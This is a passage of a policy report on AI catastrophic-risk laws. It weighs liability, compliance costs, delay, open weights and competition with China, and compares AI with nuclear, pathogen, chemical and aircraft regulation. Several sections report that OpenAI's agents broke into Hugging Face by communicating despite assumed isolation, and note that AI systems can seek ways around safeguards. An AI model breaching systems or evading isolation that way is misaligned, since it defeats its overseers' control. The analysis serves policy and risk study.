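A safeguard costing $300 million a year would be well worth buying to prevent a $100 billion attack, but the threat of damages would not persuade Larkspur to buy it. A start-up with $500 million in assets would spend at most $5 million, even to prevent the $3 billion attack. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters and the smallest developers. It is weaker still when harm is hard to prove in court. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the amounts in the last column would halve.

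The table exaggerates the problem somewhat, because companies have other reasons to avoid a disaster, including their reputation and survival. Compulsory insurance, which nuclear plants already carry, would help up to the insured amount. The sponsors' best answer is criminal punishment, since an executive can go to prison however little money the company has. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". But prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive was at fault, which will be difficult when hundreds of people worked on the agent.

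Liability has gained support outside Congress. The White House still preferred voluntary commitments at the September hearing, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Two weeks later, the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Eastland expects conflict over who pays.

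The Hawley-Murphy bill builds on hacking law, so it would cover cyberattacks by AI agents but not a chatbot's advice on making a nerve agent. Even under a broader law, victims of a chemical attack would have to show that the advice contributed to it, and the attacker may have destroyed the evidence. For downloadable models, liability has one advantage over a kill switch. A court cannot recall the weights, but it could make the developer pay for releasing them without reasonable safeguards, and that prospect might change the decision to release. Liability would have much less influence on a foreign developer with no assets in the United States.

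## Do such laws hold back innovation?

Companies, investors and politicians have objected to nearly all of these proposals, saying they would stifle innovation. The argument developed in August 2024, when California's legislature was close to passing SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53. OpenAI (2024) told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and prompt engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, called the requirements premature. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also runs a start-up, wrote in Fortune that the bill would most harm universities, small companies and open-source developers.

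The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against SB 1047. A year later, Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the firm complained in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that the next California and New York bills required complex, costly administrative processes. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). WLRN reports that in September Trump wrote that if the regulation AI companies' leaders were requesting was strong, it would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

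Wiener replied to OpenAI that its letter did not criticise a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a fair complaint, because "stifling innovation" can mean several things, and a law can have one of these effects without the others. Compliance might cost too much, models might come out later, new companies might be unable to compete, developers might stop sharing weights, or China might catch up.

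### What compliance costs

The closest thing to an official estimate of the compliance burden comes from a federal rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The bureau estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. The trade group CCIA (2024) said quarterly reports were too burdensome and asked for one or two a year.

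Several trade groups also said the estimate was too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Rinehart (2025) relays these objections in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* and gives reasons to distrust all such estimates. In 2018, federal auditors checked agencies' estimates of paperwork and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

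Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, also estimated how much work it would take to comply with New York's RAISE Act in the form the legislature first passed. AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* puts it at 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. He got these figures by asking language models to read the act and estimate the hours. This is weak evidence, since the estimates aren't based on experience running a compliance department. For the federal rule, the same method gave answers ranging from 280 to 1,140 hours.

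Even the highest figure, 2,810 hours, is small for a frontier developer. At a generous $400 an hour, the paperwork would cost about $1.1 million. That is about 1% of the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations, using the low estimate of about $100 million in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

Critics often quote much higher percentages. The Fortune opinion article *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites an industry estimate that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives 17% as an upper figure for the EU's AI Act, and costs of up to €400,000 for some systems. The 17% comes from a 2021 study of AI in high-risk uses such as hiring. That study predates the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so the figure is weak evidence of what a law on catastrophic risk would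 cost.

Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of what SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covered the state's expenses, such as the cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules.

Paperwork is also less of a burden than the rest of safety work. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in August 2026 that strengthening security around the training and testing of its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power. OpenAI made those changes after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and no statute prescribed them. Expense and delays can be attributed to a law only when they come from measures that companies would not have taken without it.

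Wiener relied on this argument in 2024, when he said SB 1047 would have laboratories carry out safety tests they had already promised (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). The argument poses a problem for supporters, because if every developer would have kept its promises anyway, the law costs almost nothing but makes nobody safer. It improves safety only when developers would otherwise have broken their promises, and those developers will find compliance more expensive.

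### Delay

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, releasing it 90 days late would lose almost $250 million in sales, about 220 times the $1.1 million above. Customers would also have to wait to use the model for work such as drug research or repairing their own software.

This matters for a law with a review before release, such as S. 5616, but it hardly matters for SB 53, which lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model. Even with a review, the loss would be smaller if officials worked alongside the developer's own testers. Developers already hold models back voluntarily. For example, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August 2026 until it had better security controls.

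Uncertainty about the law can delay a product even when no rule forbids it. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold a new image-processing Llama model from the European Union because it found the regulators unpredictable. Although that dispute was mainly about the use of personal data in training, a vague law on catastrophic risk could have a similar effect.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, whom OpenAI quoted in 2024, feared that SB 1047 might lead companies not to release their models in California. The bill never became law, so nobody can test that prediction directly. Since the milder SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the leading developers have kept releasing new models rapidly, and none is publicly known to have withheld one from California because of the law. This is reassuring, though it does not show how many models they would have released without the law.

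### Barriers to new firms

Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they burden small companies more than large ones. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules in California could create a "moat" around established developers, because newcomers would have to pay for the same staff, monitoring and committees.

Suppose the full set of duties costs any developer $2 million a year. A second version of the law has a revenue tier, like those in California, New York and Illinois, and imposes only the basic duties, which cost $200,000, on companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

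| Annual revenue | Cost without tiers, as a share of revenue | Cost with tiers, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Relative to revenue, the smallest company's burden is 100 times the largest company's without tiers, and ten times with them. But under the tiered system, a company whose revenue rises just above $500 million has to pay another $1.8 million a year.

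Steps like this can discourage growth. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French firms, which face many extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. Using administrative records and patents, they found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. Firms of that size also responded less when demand for their products rose, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules. The economists used a model fitted to the data to estimate that the rules reduced innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4%, the same effect as a 2.5% tax on profits. The loss was in minor improvements, not radical inventions.

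An AI company near the $500 million sales threshold has less reason to limit its growth than a French firm with 49 employees. If it keeps 10% of its sales as profit, another $18 million of sales would pay for the extra duties, and a company growing as fast as the leading AI developers would add that within weeks. Developers are more likely to avoid the laws by staying under the compute threshold, which would weaken the law more than it would hold back innovation. A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations and escape the American laws entirely, perhaps with little loss of capability.

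Studies of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, found larger effects. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after that date. The number of deals in Europe fell by about 18% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised fell by about 40%. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by half. *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, uses such findings to warn against AI regulation.

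The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app, while the laws on catastrophic risk cover very few companies. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* counted fewer than ten developers in early 2025 with models above even 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law does not treat a company as a frontier developer if it only uses other companies' models or builds applications on them, which is what most AI start-ups do. The investment study also measured only the first months, and it would exaggerate Europe's loss if investors had moved money from Europe to America. The GDPR evidence is a good reason not to extend frontier duties to small developers, but it does not predict how the existing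 laws will affect innovation.

The number of covered developers could still grow as computing gets cheaper. Critics of SB 1047 worried that its fixed threshold might one day cover routine models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Audits could be another barrier. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, supports national rules but argues that under the FRONTIER Act a shortage of qualified assessors could keep new laboratories out. The bill requires licensed verifiers only for very large developers, but a young company with $1 billion of investors' money and modest sales would still need an annual compliance audit, and might have to wait behind richer rivals for an auditor.

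### Open-weight models

Li objected to SB 1047 partly because she thought developers would be discouraged from sharing downloadable models if they had to be able to shut them down and could be held responsible for what others did with them. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the possible liability remained. Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the compute thresholds in the 2024 reporting rule could also burden open-source projects.

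SB 53 places fairly light demands on developers who release their model weights. It imposes no shutdown duty, and its rules on protecting weights apply only before release. An open-weight developer above the law's threshold must publish the same documents as a closed-weight one.

In practice, stricter laws would burden open-weight developers more than closed ones. After a failed review, a closed developer can add a filter and try again, even if customers already have access, but an open-weight developer has to get its safeguards right before it posts the file. Liability is also a greater burden for open-weight developers because they cannot watch for abuse or cut off a dangerous user. Some would probably stop releasing their strongest models, which would deprive researchers and hospitals that need a model on their own computers of a valuable resource.

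That loss is real, but the extra burden reflects an extra danger, not simply a drafting mistake. Lawmakers can limit the burden by applying strict duties only to models with dangerous abilities. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), argues that these duties would affect few open models, since most compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. His argument will weaken as open models improve.

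### Losing ground to China

OpenAI told Wiener in 2024 that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China, and that SB 1047 threatened that advantage. The lawyer Eden (2026) objects in *New York's RAISE Act* that New York's attorney general has no realistic way to obtain records or collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States, even though New Yorkers can use its model. American companies would then follow rules that their rivals ignore.

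The unfairness is real but small under current laws. A cost of one or two million dollars cannot decide the competition when American private investment is about ten times China's, according to the *Washington Examiner* article itself. Since 2023, China has also required security assessments and registration for many chatbots before the public can use them, though these rules mostly concern political content rather than catastrophic risk.

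A long review would matter more. The British official Peter Haigh estimates that downloadable models, many of them Chinese, are four to six months behind the frontier in hacking ability. Waiting 90 days to release a model would use up half to three-quarters of that lead in the market. The lead in the laboratory would remain, because the developer could keep working on its next model during the wait and the government could already use the finished one. A pause on development would give up the lead in both the market and the laboratory.

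Some safety rules would protect the American lead in AI. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without paying for it, so requiring developers to guard their weights makes it harder for a rival country to catch up. For the same reason, developers probably have less cause to resent this requirement than any other safety rule.

### What the rules might be worth

Supporters of regulation say it can also help innovation, because people will not use technology they do not trust. Lehane argues that a technical lead will matter little without that trust, and that wide adoption depends partly on strong safeguards. This is plausible, particularly for hospitals and banks. But he does not measure the effect, and hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots before any of these laws existed. His company also benefits if customers believe that someone has checked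 its products.

The cost of a disaster is a stronger argument. Suppose that 15 developers each spend $2 million a year on a disclosure law, or $30 million in all. The law pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion attack by 0.03 percentage points, even without counting the value of lives saved. If a review law also cost each developer $250 million a year in delayed sales, the total would rise to almost $3.8 billion, and the law would have to lower the chance by 3.8 percentage points. For a $1 billion disaster, the smallest that the state laws count, even the disclosure law would have to lower the annual chance by three percentage points.

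Nobody can measure the probabilities well enough to say whether either law would pass this test. But the calculation shows that a law that imposes little burden needs to prevent only a little harm, while one that delays every release must prevent a great deal. It also shows why supporters of strict laws talk about the largest catastrophes.

### Do large developers want rules that burden their rivals?

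OpenAI's position has changed a lot. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in August 2025 it warned Governor Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). By July 2026 it was praising the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard (Lehane, 2026). On 9 September, OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills and acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. He attributed the change to the recent jump in models' capabilities. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

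Many people suspected a commercial motive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said AI companies were "asking for barriers to entry" and called it "moat digging". He was discussing exemptions from antitrust law, which would let the companies coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House had a similar suspicion about the rules themselves. The day before Ferguson spoke, Trump had predicted that strong regulation would ruin these companies. These objections conflict, because the same rule is unlikely to both ruin the leading developers and protect them from competition.

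OpenAI gave good evidence in 2025 for the suspicion that large AI companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals. It told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and that "early-stage teams often cannot". But Lehane's proposal would apply only to a "handful" of well-funded laboratories and would exempt start-ups. A company trying to load small rivals with paperwork would want the rules to cover them. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, makes the same point about that bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

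The risk is greater for challengers large enough to be covered, and it also depends on how officials write the standards. OpenAI wants to develop industry standards with other frontier laboratories. If a regulator later adopts them, newcomers may have to copy methods that suit the incumbents' systems. An agreement among competitors to slow development would be more worrying, because it could also keep prices high. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. Companies can share such warnings without agreeing on when to release their models.

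Large developers might also want rules that are too weak to constrain them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal body that could evaluate models and recommend changes but not block a release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint*. By September it was backing the FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' proposal, each of which would let the government stop a model. "Whatever we can get through," Lehane said. That support counts against the suspicion that OpenAI wants weak rules, though the Senate proposal had no public text and supporting it committed the company to little.

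The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in asking Senate leaders to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards (ARI, 2026). Having the government set standards is a better safeguard against regulatory capture than guessing at companies' motives. Kimura thought that OpenAI's request could both protect its business and be necessary. A rule should be judged by whom it covers, who writes the standards and whether it reduces the danger.

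### Which objections hold for which laws

The objections have already made the laws milder. Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation. For a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, that is far more than SB 53's limit of $1 million. Cooley reports that New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Opinion has also moved. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point".

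| Objection | Disclosure (California, New York) | Audits and emergency orders (FRONTIER Act) | Review before release (S. 5616) | Pause on development (Sanders and Casar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Weak | Moderate, with no good estimate | Moderate | Minor beside the lost work |
| Delay | Weak | Strong only if officials issue an order | Strong for a developer that waits | Very strong |
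| Barriers to new firms | Weak | Moderate if auditors are scarce | Moderate, since start-ups can run out of money while waiting | Very strong for new frontier developers |
| Harm to open weights | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong for new frontier models |
| Losing ground to China | Weak | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Strong without an international agreement |

The disclosure laws place a light burden on companies, largely because companies write their own plans and no official can delay a release. For the same reasons, the laws might not stop a dangerous model. Lawmakers who want more protection will have to accept that it will slow innovation somewhat, but they can limit this effect by applying the strictest duties only to the few models with demonstrated dangerous abilities.

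## What can be learned from the regulation of other catastrophic risks?

The United States regulates several industries in which an accident, a theft or sabotage could kill hundreds of people. Nobody may build or run a nuclear reactor without a federal licence. Laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens must register, and high-risk chemical sites had to guard their stocks until the law expired in 2023. In aviation, the government approves each design but lets the manufacturer's staff do much of the checking.

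| | Nuclear power | Pathogens and synthetic DNA | Chemical sites, until July 2023 | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | Building or running a reactor | Holding a listed pathogen or toxin; buying DNA with federal research money | Holding more than a set amount of a listed chemical | Designing or building an aircraft for sale |
| Who must prove safety | The company that wants the licence | The laboratory; the DNA supplier | The site's owner, in a security plan | The manufacturer |
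| Who inspects | Federal inspectors, some based at the plant | Federal health and agriculture officials; NIST for DNA screening | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Federal officials, and company staff acting for them |
| Who can stop the activity | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The same officials; agencies that fund research can withdraw money | CISA | The Federal Aviation Administration |
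| Who pays for a disaster | Reactor owners, through a compulsory pool of about $16 billion | No special fund | No special fund | Airlines and manufacturers, through insurance and lawsuits |

### Licensing a reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company that wants to run a reactor must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant will adequately protect public health and safety. In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would instead put the burden of proof on the government, because the commerce secretary would have to justify suspending a model.

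The NRC continues to inspect nuclear plants after licensing them. It normally bases at least two resident inspectors at each site, and they can enter the control room unannounced. It can also close a plant immediately. In March 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the reactors stayed off for about two years. The NRC already had inspectors at the site but acted on a tip-off, so even daily inspection did not remove the need for people to report what they saw.

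In 1986 the NRC also stated how much risk is acceptable. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 1 in 2,000 Americans each year at the time, so the goal works out to about 1 in 2 million a year. Engineers generally use a simpler benchmark of no more than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. No American law on AI sets a comparable limit on the likelihood of a catastrophe.

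### Did licensing make reactors expensive?

Critics of the NRC point out that American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, as safety rules multiplied and builders had to alter half-finished plants. Preparing an application is also expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on the application for its first design. An entrepreneur with $50 million could not have afforded that, even with a better reactor.

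The NRC's defenders blame the builders for much of the cost. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They found that safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia fit this account. The NRC licensed them in about four years, but the company then took more than eleven years to build them, at over twice the original budget. The two explanations overlap, though, because builders do some of the supervision and rework to satisfy inspectors.

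Congress and President Trump have largely sided with the critics. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. Slow approval can cause deaths if a country burns coal while it waits for new reactors.

Even 18 months would be far too long for AI, where a leading model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. The 90-day first review in S. 5616 is closer to the industry's pace but leaves little time for the kind of analysis reactor licensing depends on.

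### Multiplying along an accident path

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. They list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate the chance of each step, multiply the chances within each sequence, and add up the results.

| Step | Assumed chance |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 0.04 a year |
| All its diesel generators then fail | 0.002 |
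| A cooling pump driven by steam also fails | 0.1 |
| The crew doesn't restore power in time | 0.25 |

The product is 0.000002 a year, or once in 500,000 years. If the owner installs a pump that fails one time in 50 instead of one in 10, the frequency falls to once in 2.5 million years. The owner can compare that improvement with the benefit of buying another generator, so the method is useful even when the total is uncertain.

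Each number must reflect the steps before it. Suppose a flood that happens once in 1,000 years cuts the grid connection and ruins every generator. The calculation for that path is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.000025 a year. The flood is 40 times rarer than an ordinary power cut but over 12 times more likely to damage the core, because it removes two protections at once. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators.

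The method's early history suggests that it identifies the main sources of risk better than it estimates the total. Norman Rasmussen led the first large American study of this kind, published in 1975. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary, after reviewers concluded that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted because a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Designers had worried most about large pipes breaking, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk.

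### Why the same sum fails for an AI model

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this calculation can't be done for general-purpose models. Engineers know or can model the failure rates of the generators, transformers and breakers in an electricity network, but nobody can identify which of the billions of numbers in an AI model make it refuse a dangerous request, or look up how often they fail.

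There is also little data on AI accidents. Reactor operators have decades of records on pumps and valves, while a new AI model may do things that no earlier model could. Developers also keep changing their models, so a risk estimate may no longer apply three months later. Testing can't make up for the missing data because it may not reveal everything a model can do.

The hardest problem is that an AI system, unlike a pump or a valve, can look for a way around its safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how this can make a risk estimate badly wrong. An assessor who believed that OpenAI's agents were isolated from one another would have put the chance of hundreds of them attacking together at practically zero. Once the agents could exchange messages, whatever one discovered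 was available to the rest, much as the flood in the reactor example defeats several protections at once.

National security analysts often define risk more broadly, as threat times vulnerability times consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies this formula to AI and warns that AI may raise all three factors. An AI model that is better at hacking gives an attacker more skill and may also leave defenders less time to respond. Analysts therefore can't assume that the other factors stay the same when one changes.

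Wisakanto and colleagues propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and recording every assumption. Their method covers many possible routes to harm, but each in less detail. The bands reflect uncertainty better than a precise figure would, but they widen quickly when an assessor multiplies them. If a path has four steps, each with a chance between 1% and 10%, the chance of the whole path is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. The upper figure equals the yearly benchmark for reactor core damage, and the lower one is 10,000 times smaller.

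A regulator could not fairly refuse a licence based on that estimate, but it could require the developer to list the paths and explain what blocks each one. In OpenAI's case, the list should have included "the agents can communicate", and someone would have had to check the shared software store.

### Paying for a nuclear disaster

Reactor owners must carry insurance under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor.

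Ninety-five contributions total about $15 billion, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) adds the $500 million for the damaged site, for a total of $15.5 billion. A court can approve a 5% surcharge, which brings the pool to roughly $16.3 billion. If that runs out, Congress must consider further relief. Owners pay most of the pool only after an accident, so it costs them little in ordinary years. Insurance for a site with one reactor averaged about $1.1 million in 2025.

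Victims benefit because plant owners accept all liability for damages that courts award to the public and give up most of their legal defences, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) explains. A family near the plant doesn't have to work out whether the operator or a valve manufacturer was at fault. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The compensation bill for Fukushima, a far larger disaster, has passed ¥10 trillion, several times what the American pool could pay.

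The limit on liability is the controversial part. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission credits it with encouraging private investment, and companies probably wouldn't have built the first commercial reactors if their liability had been unlimited. Critics call it a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay to insure the public against the worst accidents.

A similar pool would partly fix a weakness of the AI liability bills, which is that a company can't pay damages larger than its assets. Suppose ten developers each carried $500 million of insurance and promised to pay another $1 billion after a disaster at any of them. The insurance of the developer responsible and the ten payments would total $10.5 billion, enough for most disasters but only about a tenth of the cost of a $100 billion attack. Every developer would also have a financial reason to care about its rivals' security. The nuclear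 industry set up its own inspection body within months of Three Mile Island, because an accident at the worst plant threatened all the others.

Copying the scheme for AI would be difficult. Investigators can tell which reactor had an accident, but they might never learn which AI model helped an attacker. Insurers would also struggle to set a fair premium because they have almost no past claims to learn from. A new AI developer might not have $1 billion to contribute, and exempting it from the contribution would remove coverage where it was most needed.

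### Pathogens and the DNA to make them

The Federal Select Agent Program controls about 60 pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register before it can hold them, the FBI checks the people who will have access, and federal inspectors visit the laboratory. Officials can suspend its registration. Congress created the first version of the program in 1996, after a man with no legitimate need for plague bacteria obtained them by mail, and strengthened it after the anthrax letters of 2001.

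The programme depends on a list and on control of physical samples, and synthetic DNA weakens both. Companies make genetic material to a customer's design, and an AI model may eventually help someone design a sequence that resembles nothing on the list. But the design must still be turned into physical material, so ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes DNA suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between knowledge and a usable pathogen. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check the customer and refuse the sale.

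For years American suppliers screened nucleic acid orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces government guidance back to 2010 and describes how President Biden's executive order on AI made it a condition of research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* set out those conditions in April 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace them, and the replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

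The new policy is stricter. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that NIST will test the screening tools, and that suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. New machines must not run a job unless an approved screening tool has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years. The full rules apply from October 2027.

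The largest gap, identified in that article's title, is that a company or individual spending private money can still buy from a supplier that screens nobody. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, relays further doubts from American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the rules but thought an attacker might evade the minimum length by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use or other ways of altering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would receive enough money for the work.

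Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would make screening mandatory. They have unusual backing. An open letter announced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. The DNA companies' support is stronger evidence in the rule's favor than the AI companies', because the rule would mostly burden the DNA industry. But responsible DNA suppliers also want to stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names industry support as one reason mandatory screening has gained momentum, but lists regulatory capture among the dangers.

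An American law would not cover a purchase made abroad from a foreign supplier, and about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins suggests that requiring foreign companies to screen if they want American customers could spread the practice without a treaty. For biological risks, screening may well do more good per dollar than any rule on AI models, because it works against an attacker who uses a downloaded model, a foreign model or no model at all.

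### Chemical sites after 2023

Congress let the main programme for securing chemical sites, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, expire. The programme began in 2007 and covered sites that held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals. Owners reported their stocks to the government, which sorted the most dangerous sites into four tiers. About 3,200 sites had to write a security plan, have it approved by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and admit inspectors. CISA checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watch list and could order a site to stop operating.

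Chemical companies supported the programme, and the House voted almost unanimously to extend it in July 2023. But Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's authority expired on 28 July. CISA could no longer require plans, carry out compulsory inspections or check names, and could only offer voluntary advice. Before the lapse, more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme.

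Nobody knows which rules will suit the AI models of 2032. An expiry date in an AI law would force Congress to reconsider compute thresholds that may have become useless. But if Congress is busy or one senator objects, the protection lapses even if the danger remains. A required review that leaves the old rules in force until Congress replaces them would avoid this.

### Boeing checks its own aircraft

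The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to run tests and approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than outsiders do, and flying in large airliners became very safe under this system.

Boeing's 737 MAX showed how the arrangement can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on one sensor. In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. During development Boeing gave the software more power over the aircraft, but key FAA officials did not understand the change, partly because the FAA had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading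 set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China and Europe grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

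Wisakanto and colleagues cite aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Boeing's 737 MAX had crashed twice in fewer than a million flights. If those flights averaged two and a half hours, that is roughly one crash per million hours, about 1,000 times the target. The target was sensible, but Boeing's calculation depended on a wrong assumption about pilots, and the official reviewers lacked the information to challenge it.

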